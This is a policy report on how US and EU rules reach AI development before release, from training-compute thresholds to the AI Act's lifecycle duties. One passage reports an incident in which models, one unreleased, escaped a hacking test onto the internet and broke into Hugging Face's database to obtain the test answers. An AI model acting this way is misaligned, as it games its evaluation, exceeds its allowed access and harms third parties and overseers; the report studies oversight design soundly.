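# Which stages of AI development fall under oversight: pre-deployment decisions, training and funding

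## Stages of AI development and how a rule can reach them

People make many decisions about an AI model before anyone outside its developer can use it. They fund the work, choose the model's purpose, gather data, train the model and try it out on their own tasks. Governments have written most of their AI safety rules to apply from release (also called deployment), when a model becomes available to anyone outside the organisation that built it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this approach to product law, where a manufacturer's duties begin when the goods enter the market.

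The habit of regulating at release fits AI imperfectly, because a developer settles much of what a model knows and can do months earlier, and can put the model to serious use without ever releasing it. How far a rule can reach those earlier decisions, often called upstream decisions, depends a good deal on who makes them and what outsiders can find out about them.

### The stages

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts published in February 2026, divides AI development into six steps, from data collection to monitoring after release. Funding and design come before these steps. In practice the steps overlap, and different organisations sometimes carry out different ones.

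Investors, company boards, government agencies and charities make funding decisions. A leading general-purpose system built from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders can often learn how much funding a developer received, since investors announce deals and agencies publish grants, but they rarely learn what the developer promised in return. In the next stage, design, the developer's research leads choose the model's intended capabilities, size and architecture. Outsiders can see little of this until the developer chooses to publish it.

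During data collection, engineers and data workers gather, clean and filter the material the model will learn from. They can leave out material, such as text containing dangerous knowledge, so the model never learns from it (data exclusion). Researchers have repeatedly found that developers disclose little about their training data, and do so inconsistently.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest training run, in which the model learns general patterns from a large dataset. It takes weeks or months and, at the frontier, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whoever controls the chips decides when the run starts and how long it lasts. This is probably the easiest stage to detect before release. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, points out that satellites can photograph some of the data centres, and that cloud companies already meter their customers'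 computation to bill them. An outsider can learn the size of the effort this way, but not what the model is learning.

Post-training is further training that shapes a pretrained model's skills and behaviour, for example by rewarding good answers. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Post-training needs less computation than pretraining and more human labour, so it is harder to spot from outside. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used.

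The next stage is internal use, in which the developer operates the model only inside its own organisation. According to Kwon and Casper, staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model write to the company's code or launch training runs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described its model Claude as playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". A regulator has to rely almost entirely on what the company decides to tell it about this stage, because internal use doesn't generate the user complaints, press coverage, outside research and scrutiny from competitors that released models do.

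At release, the developer's managers decide whether to offer the model as a finished product, through paid access to a programming interface (API), or with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters. Outsiders can then test the model themselves. The developer monitors how people use the model and issues fixes, but it cannot make anyone who downloaded open weights install those fixes.

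### Trigger, reach and power

A rule's trigger, reach and power are separate properties. Its trigger is the event or measurement that brings a developer under the rule. Its reach is the set of stages whose decisions the rule lets an authority see, set conditions on or stop. Its power is which of those three things the authority may do. A rule triggered by release can also govern other stages, but people easily confuse trigger with reach and assume it can't.

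Suppose a country passes a law on apps that tell foragers which mushrooms are safe to eat. Before releasing such an app, a company must give the regulator a list of the photo collections on which it trained the model. The trigger is release. The reach goes all the way back to data collection, and the power is only to see. Small amendments change the power and leave the trigger alone:

| Version of the mushroom law | Trigger | Reach | Power |
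| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company files its list of photo collections | Release | Data collection | To see |
| Regulator can also make it drop a mislabelled collection and retrain | Release | Data collection, training | To see and set conditions |
| Regulator can also refuse the release | Release | Data collection, training, release | To see, set conditions and stop the release |

The law probably also has some effect before its trigger, because a company that knows it must file the list has a reason to choose its photos carefully from the start. But the law has two gaps that no amendment to its power will close. First, a company that builds the model for use only in its own canning plant never files anything. Second, by the time the regulator finds the mislabelled photos, the company has already paid for the training, so the dispute is over whether to throw away a finished model.

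A rule can also apply early but require little. For example, a law could require developers to notify the government whenever they begin a very large training run, without requiring them to disclose anything else. Approval regulation is at the other extreme, since a developer needs a government licence to proceed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring approval at three points (training, release of weights and API access) and compares this with American drug regulation, where the regulator gets involved long before a company can sell anything.

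### Measuring training compute

A rule that takes hold before release needs a trigger that someone can measure before release. Lawmakers have often chosen training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One such operation is a single addition or multiplication. An amount of training compute above which a rule applies is a compute threshold. The standard estimate, which *C3P* (2026), a paper on models of bacterial genes, describes as a common heuristic, is:

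$$C = 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (small pieces of data) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which gives 2. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4.

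Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute and its partners, makes a convenient example because its developers published the inputs. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, list 40.3 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens, where each token is one letter of DNA. So:

$$6 \times (40.3 \times 10^{9}) \times (9.3 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.25 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

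This matches their estimate. Rounding to 40 billion parameters gives 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The figure is approximate because it ignores numerical precision and sequence length. It also depends on which training phases one counts. About 7.7 trillion of the tokens belong to what Brixi and colleagues call pretraining, and the rest to a later phase on longer stretches of DNA. Pretraining alone comes to about 1.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

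The same paper puts Meta's language model Llama 3.1 at 3.64 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 16 times as much. The largest training runs have now likely passed 10<sup>26</sup>. A threshold meant to cover only the biggest general-purpose models will therefore not cover a very large biological model.

$N$ and $D$ can be counted in more than one way. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Brixi and colleagues count the 37 billion and get 3.28 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Counting all of them would give about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or 18 times more. For the protein model ESM3, they list 98 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. Applying the formula to those figures gives 4.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, less than half of the 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> they report, probably because the model went over the same data more than once and $D$ has to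 include every pass.

Compute is attractive as a trigger because a developer can calculate it from the training plan before the run begins. But it is only a proxy for capability, which is what regulators care about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models over time.

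### The case for early oversight

In Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků argues that tests before release are necessary but come too late for some risks, such as a dangerous model getting out or doing damage while its developer is still deciding what to do with it. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, explained the underlying problem in January 2025. A company can stop misuse by customers by taking a model off its public API, and can stop internal misuse by having staff stop using it. But once a training run is over, someone can steal the stored weights even if nobody ever runs the model, so in that sense training is harder to undo than release to paying customers.

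There is less evidence of theft than the argument might suggest. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights. Janků cites the leak of Meta's LLaMA, but Meta had already begun sharing that model with outside researchers. In April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating whether an online group had accessed Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. According to Fortune (2026), members of the group reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, which the company had described as too dangerous to release. That was unauthorised use rather than theft of weights, and Anthropic had already given selected companies access.

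A better example involves a model's own behaviour. The security vendor ThreatDown relays OpenAI's account of an internal test of hacking ability, in which OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, found a way onto the open internet. They then broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. A rule triggered by release would not yet have applied to the unreleased model. The usual remedy is to test earlier, but here the test itself led to the harm, so early tests also need effective containment.

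Open-weight models provide another argument for early oversight. Nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded copies, though this alone only justifies a strict check just before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a reason to start earlier. It reports that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times more effective at preventing later malicious retraining than defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. If the best protection is a decision about data, it is less expensive for an authority to require it before training than at release.

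Janků also stresses that tests miss problems. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users after its launch, people got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day, and researchers have stripped a model's safeguards for as little as $200. These examples are old, but the 2026 report still describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests and in real use. These failures don't clearly favour early rules, though. If testers cannot find a dangerous ability in a finished model, a regulator reading a training plan will hardly do better. Missed capabilities seem to be at least as strong a reason for monitoring after release. Janků's answer is to define some kinds of system as too risky to build, which avoids the need to test them but requires lawmakers to decide in advance which systems those are.

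Finally, some choices are expensive to reverse. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) examines a catalogue of 938 tools for trustworthy AI kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The 24 certification schemes in the catalogue mostly cover validation and operation, and much less often design or data collection. The paper warns that a flaw built in early, such as biased data, may be too costly to fix by the time an auditor finds it. That is plausible given the price of a training run, but the study counts schemes and does not measure repair costs.

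### The case for acting at release

METR accepts that checks at release make sense if most of the danger comes from malicious customers or mass adoption, as it does with ordinary products. Many AI harms look like that. For those, waiting until release has advantages, which LawAI's primer sets out without taking a side.

The main argument against upstream rules, such as rules on training, is that harms are easier to specify when someone can see how people use the model. The same knowledge of virology could help a weapons programme or a vaccine laboratory, and a model that can write a marketing email can also write a phishing email. A rule on training has to restrict both uses or neither, whereas a rule on a medical product can set a maximum error rate that the regulator can check against results from real patients. LawAI cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who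 hold that "AI safety is not a model property" because harm depends on context. Strictly, this is an argument for regulating applications, which can come even later than a model's release, but it still counts against upstream rules.

LawAI makes exceptions for harms that are irreversible or arrive too fast for anyone to respond, where prevention is more valuable, and for outputs that are harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse material. The disagreement therefore depends largely on which harms one has in mind, but also on what power the regulator has. A regulator has to predict what a model would do in order to forbid its training run, but not to receive a description of its training data. The objection about prediction is therefore strong against early licensing and fairly weak against early disclosure. Disclosure has other drawbacks, including the exposure of trade secrets.

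The remaining argument is that a release trigger lets a university group train and study a model without asking permission. Rules on data may also face constitutional challenges in the United States, where the Supreme Court has held that the "creation and dissemination of information are speech". The EU's AI Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act never defines scientific research. The boundary is hardest to draw inside the largest developers. A company that uses its best model to design experiments for the next one is doing research in the ordinary sense, but this is also one of the internal uses that Kwon and Casper single out as high-stakes.

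## How US federal policy moved from training reports to tests before release

Federal oversight began with training and later shifted to the period shortly before release. *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report on very large training runs, including planned ones. President Donald Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later. In 2026 his administration set up a voluntary scheme in which companies show the government new models shortly before release. Six companies then signed a pledge about their internal controls.

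### Reporting a planned training run

The 2023 order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by making it easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. According to *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a summary by the law firm Covington, the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models to provide information on an ongoing basis. The rule could therefore apply while a company was still planning a model, which is about as early as a rule can apply without covering funding.

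A company had to tell the department about:

- its ongoing and planned training, and how it protected that training from physical and digital attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous behaviour out of it

According to the law firm Brownstein, anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report it and its total computing power.

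The order let the department see a great deal, but not forbid a run, change it or make the company wait for an answer. The order didn't specifically mention the contents of the training data, but officials could probably have asked about them under the broad duty to describe "activities related to training".

The order left the department to define which models counted. Until the department did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if it was trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Meta's Llama 3.1 used about a third of the general threshold. The protein model ESM3, announced in June 2024 while the order was in force, used about 1% of the general threshold but more than ten times the biological one. By the 6 × *N* × *D* formula, a DNA model with 7 billion parameters reaches 10<sup>23</sup> operations after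 training on about 2.4 trillion letters.

The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, so the meaning of "primarily" matters a lot, but the order set no percentage. A developer who mixed enough ordinary text into a DNA dataset could have argued for the higher threshold. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model also mentioned "tens of billions of parameters", so it isn't clear that the 7-billion-parameter model above would have had to be reported at all.

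The duty to report clusters helped with general models but not much with biological ones. It applied, in the interim, to clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At that speed a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 12 \text{ days}$$

Real training runs at well below the theoretical maximum speed, so a month is more realistic. A company without a reportable cluster would have needed a long time to train a reportable general model. But a biological training run of 10<sup>23</sup> operations takes under 17 minutes at the theoretical maximum, or a little over a day on a cluster a hundred times smaller. Officials could not have found such runs by looking for big clusters, so they had to rely on developers to report them.

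Biden could impose these duties without Congress because of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, notes that this gave the order more binding force than agency directives usually have. The order relied on a part of the act that lets the government survey companies about the country's industrial base, and companies that refuse to answer can be fined. Critics thought applying a law about war production to commercial software was a stretch. The choice of law also helps explain why the order only required reporting, since a power to survey companies is a weak legal basis for licensing them.

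### The proposed rule of 2024

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent regulation to replace the interim arrangement. It had already run a pilot survey of some companies.

Under the proposal, a company would notify the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or planned to start one within six months. The bureau would then send questions about the training, the weights, the red-team results and other matters of safety or national security, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The same rules would apply to large computing clusters. The bureau expected the proposal to affect no more than about 15 companies.

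The six-month window addressed a gap in the order, which applied to companies that showed "an intent to develop" a model but did not say how firm that intent had to be. Companies often abandon or resize training runs, so a duty to report every idea would have produced many useless reports. But the draft rule contained only the general threshold, so a repeat of ESM3's training run would apparently have gone unreported, even though biological risk was one of the order's main concerns.

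The bureau never finished the rule. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, arguing that it hindered innovation, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the repealing order as Executive Order 14148, which listed Biden's actions to rescind. It's hard to judge how much the government lost, because companies answered the surveys in confidence and outsiders can't tell whether any answer led an official or a developer to act differently.

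### A voluntary review shortly before release

For the next year and a half the federal government imposed no comparable duty. According to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, the administration's approach began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to work with developers on a voluntary framework for testing "covered frontier models" before release. The administration completed the framework on 1 August.

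The framework stayed private, so most of what outsiders know about when it applies comes from the June order. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* says the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models are covered. To decide, the agency uses a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", as quoted in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The Center for American Progress describes covered models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available.

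This trigger is based on hacking ability, which is much closer to what the government cares about than compute is, and it doesn't exempt a dangerous model because its developer found a way to train it with less compute. But while a company can work out compute from a training plan, it needs a working or at least partly trained model to measure hacking ability. If the benchmark is classified, the developer also may not know in advance where the line is. A trigger based on measured capability therefore tends to push oversight towards the end of development, whatever policymakers intend.

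The choice of benchmark also affects whether biological models are covered. Judging by these descriptions, a model trained only on DNA or proteins would not be, because it isn't general-purpose and can't hack computer systems. The 2023 order treated such models as risky enough to warrant a threshold a thousand times lower than the general one.

The government's review also comes late in development. Quaggin, in *Trump's AI order seeks security safeguards without slowing race with China*, reports that the government can examine a model up to 30 days before its public release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that this was negotiated down from 90 days in a May draft, which Trump put off signing after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser. A 90-day window might have overlapped with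 post-training for some models, giving developers a chance to fix problems as part of their normal work. Thirty days before release, a developer has usually finished the model and may have announced a release date.

The order involves the departments responsible for defence, the Treasury, homeland security and commerce in the reviews, along with the NSA. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, adds that the framework would provide "secure early access for trusted partners" to strengthen cybersecurity. That suggests a purpose besides judging the model, which is to let defenders use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get hold of the model. A finished model suits this purpose, while a report about a training plan would be nearly useless.

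The fact sheet also rules out using the order to create any compulsory licence or clearance for the "development, publication, release or distribution of AI models". Because this includes "development", the administration was ruling out permits for training as well as release, at least under this order.

#### How voluntary, and how secret

In late July, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the open questions still included the exact review process, the definition of a frontier model and "whether it is truly voluntary after all". In June the administration had applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to remove them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. Other developers that saw this may not feel free to decline an invitation to share their next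 model. The federal government thus had a way to stop a model, but it used export law to do so and acted after release.

The White House showed the completed framework to some companies in August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic attended a White House meeting that month and that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. Stan (2026), citing the news site Semafor in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that smaller and open-source developers had largely not seen the document. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, then told Trump that the framework "must be public" (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A day later, on 10 September, CBS News reported that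 the White House had still not published it.

Their complaint is partly about fair competition. A large company that knows what the reviewers look for can prepare for it during training, while a small one has to guess. There is also a safety problem, because the White House mostly left developers of open-weight models out of the preview. Review before release is more valuable for those models than for any others, since nobody can recall open weights.

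Some secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the hacking benchmark would help attackers, and would let developers train their models to do well or badly on it. But the government could publish the rules about who has to submit a model, how long the review takes, and what happens if the reviewers find a problem without revealing the test questions.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general). The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump posted the two-page accord on social media the same day, so unlike the testing framework, it was public from the start.

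*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems. The controls should address cyber, biological and chemical risks and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the agreement as quoted in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

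The accord had no dates. The companies agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the commitments from the White House's statement:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
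| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The order of the dates is a little odd because the companies will hire auditors a month before they have the minimum standards the auditors would presumably check. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

On paper, the controls cover training as well as release. According to Mascellino's summary, companies promise to monitor capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", so a company that tests a model only in the week before launch would break its promise. A company could sensibly comply by saving copies of the model at intervals during a training run, testing each one, and having an agreed procedure for when a copy does something alarming. It is less clear whether "deployment" includes the company's own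 use of an unreleased model. The clause about hacking suggests it should, since the incidents that prompted it happened while companies were testing models internally.

The accord doesn't appear to cover the earliest decisions, such as what to build and what data to use. Monitoring a model during training shows a company how the model is developing, but doesn't require anyone to justify those decisions. An auditor checking whether the controls work can approve them without looking at the dataset.

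Under the accord, the companies control the oversight of training. Each company employs the internal team and hires the auditor, and both report to its board. These arrangements give no government agency a right to see anything. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism, and "morally binding" is Trump's own phrase for the agreement. The signatories did accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

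Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face, which is some evidence that internal warnings can fail without outside pressure. Independent auditors and a board committee are a reasonable response to this kind of failure, because they give a worried employee someone to tell besides the manager who wants to launch. Whether they help will depend on details the companies have yet to settle, such as whether an auditor can see a model during training. Some of the companies have already gone further and let outside evaluators work inside them.

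### An unfinished model in 2024 and in December 2026

The June order has the same purpose as what Trump had abolished, but it differs in which stages of development the government can see. PPC Land describes the order as a revival because both rest on the idea that the government should have information about powerful models before the public gets them.

| What the government might want to know | 2024 | December 2026 |
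| --- | --- | --- |
| Is a company planning a very large training run? | The company had to report it | The company can choose to mention it |
| How does the company protect the training run and the weights? | The company had to report it | An auditor may check some of this, and reports to the company's board |
| What can the model do? | The company had to hand over its red-team results | The NSA can assess hacking ability if the company submits the model, up to 30 days before release |
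| Is someone training a large biological model? | The developer had to report it above 10<sup>23</sup> operations | The testing framework, as outsiders describe it, does not cover such models |

The table covers only these federal schemes. State laws in California, New York and Illinois impose some duties of their own, and a Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make federal evaluation mandatory.

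The newer arrangement is arguably better in one respect, because the NSA can now run tests that draw on classified knowledge of how real attackers work, whereas under the 2023 order the government received companies' accounts of their own tests. The change is smaller than it looks, though, because the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had already signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models before release. In 2024 the federal government had both compulsory reports on training and voluntary pre-release tests, and by December 2026 it had expanded the tests and dropped the reports.

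A company might decide in November to start a training run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations the following March and release the model in September. If the 2024 proposal had become law, the company would have notified the Bureau of Industry and Security in its next quarterly report, before the run started, and answered questions about security while it could still easily change its plans. Under the arrangements of December 2026, the NSA would first see the model in August, if the company volunteered it. If the company decided in July to cancel the release and use the model only to help build its successor, the 2024 rule would still have applied, but the 2026 framework's review window would never open, because it opens 30 days before a public release.

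## EU duties that begin with pretraining

If the company in that example planned to sell its model in Europe, it would also have to report the training run to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the Commission, usually before pretraining starts. Such an early duty is a little surprising because the Act is otherwise a product law.

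The Act's trigger for models is "placing on the market", an EU product law term for first supplying something in the EU in the course of business, whether for money or free. Nearly all the duties concerning models fall on the "provider", which is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A Californian company becomes a provider by offering its API to customers in France, but a company that never supplies its model to anyone is arguably not one.

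The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) extend how much of a model's development these duties cover, without changing what triggers them. Under the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), providers of the most powerful models are expected to manage risks along the "entire model lifecycle", which the Commission takes to begin at the start of the large pretraining run. Funding, design and small experimental runs come before that point, so they fall outside the lifecycle. Anything the same company later makes from that run counts as the same model. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

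### Two compute thresholds

The first threshold helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, which under the Act means it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset.

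The rule of thumb has exceptions. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a smaller model counts as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they built the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

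The second threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". This means a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could spread widely and harm public health, security or society as a whole. Training Llama 3.1 took nearly four times this amount of compute, and training DeepSeek V3 took about a third of it. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

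For this threshold, a company has to count nearly all the computation that contributes to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data it later discards. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose behaviour a smaller model learns to imitate (distillation). A company could therefore train a large model, keep it private and sell a small imitation under the threshold. It's unclear whether this would work, because the Commission also mentions distillation as one way a provider develops a single model.

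A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before pretraining. A company that decided in mid-November to start a run in March would have to notify the Commission by about the end of November. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a company that expects to use 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could end up using 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The Commission therefore wants companies whose initial estimates are below the threshold to keep tracking their compute.

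The notification contains little. The company gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how it calculated it. It can argue that the model won't be among the most advanced, for instance by forecasting its benchmark scores, but it can't avoid the classification by citing its safeguards. The company doesn't need permission to start training. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the 2024 American proposal, but the American questionnaire would have covered much more, including how the company protected the weights.

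### What companies promise to do during training

The Act describes the duties for systemic-risk models only in general terms. A voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, gives the details, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means and can expect more questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

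The safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets out commitments for different points in a model's development:

| When | What the company does |
| --- | --- |
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before market placement | Finalises a "framework" that describes how it will measure and limit risks, then shows it to the AI Office within five business days |
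| At trigger points throughout the lifecycle | Runs lighter tests of the model |
| Throughout the lifecycle | Applies safety and security measures, and reports serious incidents |
| Before market placement | Completes a full risk assessment |
| By market placement | Gives the AI Office a full report on the model |

The company chooses the trigger points for the lighter tests and justifies them in its framework. It could define them by time, compute or stage of development. For example, it could run an automated test of virology knowledge after every 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or twenty times in a run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. These tests don't have to meet the scientific standards of the full assessment, but the company should look more closely if the results are worrying.

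The most demanding commitment is that a company will continue developing a model, put it on the market or use it only if the risks are acceptable. The company must define measurable levels of capability in advance, decide which risks it would accept at each level, and leave a safety margin. Taken literally, this means that a bad test result during pretraining should stop the run until the company has dealt with the problem. However, the company itself sets the limits and judges whether the model has exceeded them. The specific responses in the code are withholding or recalling the model, adding safeguards and reassessing the risk, and none explicitly requires a pause in training.

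The first safeguard in the code's list of examples is filtering the training data, although the code refers there to data that could give a model bad tendencies, such as misleading accounts of its own reasoning. Companies can choose other measures instead, but signatories must protect a model's weights until they publish or delete them, and can tighten the protection as the model becomes more capable. This security duty partly addresses METR's worry about theft because it applies before release. A company is exempt from it if its model is less capable than one that anybody can already download.

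The full report covers the training method and data, the reasons for accepting the remaining risks, any use of the model to develop other models, and plans for the next six months. A regulator would want to know much of this during training, but the company need not hand it over until the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. If training starts in March and the model is released in September, the AI Office could have the compute estimate and the company's general framework by the New Year, but learn only in September how the company applied the framework to this model. The framework does include one forward-looking item, an estimate of when the company expects to build a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached.

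### A model that stays inside the company

Suppose the company cancels the release in July and gives the model to its own staff, some of whom work in Dublin. It is unclear whether the Act's duties still apply, because its provisions on this point conflict.

Two provisions favour the company, especially while its staff are only testing the model. Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose models, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company markets a model or puts it into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A third provision, Article 2(6), excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, but it probably wouldn't help here because the company built the model to sell.

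The opposite argument starts from Article 3(11), which defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system for one's own use in the EU. An AI system is roughly a model plus the software that lets people use it. If the Dublin engineers get a coding assistant built on the new model, the company has arguably put a system into service, and the exclusion in Article 2(8) no longer applies. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

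Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. One could read this as cancelling the exception for these models, or as a reminder that strict duties apply once they are on the market. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't create a duty by itself, so the company would have a respectable case under either reading.

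The Commission's guidelines take a middle position. They count some internal use as market placement, namely when a company couldn't supply its customers without the work the model does, or when that work affects the rights of people in the EU. The answer then depends on what the staff do with the model:

| Internal use | Do the general-purpose duties plausibly apply? |
| --- | --- |
| Running experiments to design the next model | Doubtful, because this looks most like excluded research and development |
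| Maintaining the code of a chatbot that the company sells in the EU | Probably, if the work is essential to the service |
| Ranking applicants for jobs in Dublin | Very likely, because it affects their rights |
| Summarising staff meetings | Probably not, unless the recital's sentence on systemic risk overrides the exception |

If the duties apply, the company would have to meet all of them. It would need technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, even though the public can't use the model. It would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. Under the code, the full assessment and report would be due when the first qualifying internal use began.

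Even if the duties don't apply, the Commission still knows about the run, because the company planned a release and notified before training. A company that intended from the start to keep its model private might never notify, since the guidelines refer to companies that train a model "with a view to placing it on the market". The duty to notify therefore depends partly on the company's intentions, which outsiders can't easily check.

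The Commission's broad definition of a model narrows this gap. If the company sells anything it developed from the same pretraining run, the private versions are part of a marketed model's lifecycle. The code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, such as helpful-only versions. To stay outside the rules, a company would have to keep everything from the run to itself, which would be expensive. A company is more likely to delay its release, which lets it use the model for months, relying on its own lighter tests, before the AI Office sees a full assessment.

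### Rules on training data

Data collection mostly happens before the large pretraining run, so it falls outside the Commission's definition of the lifecycle. The Act covers data collection through separate rules.

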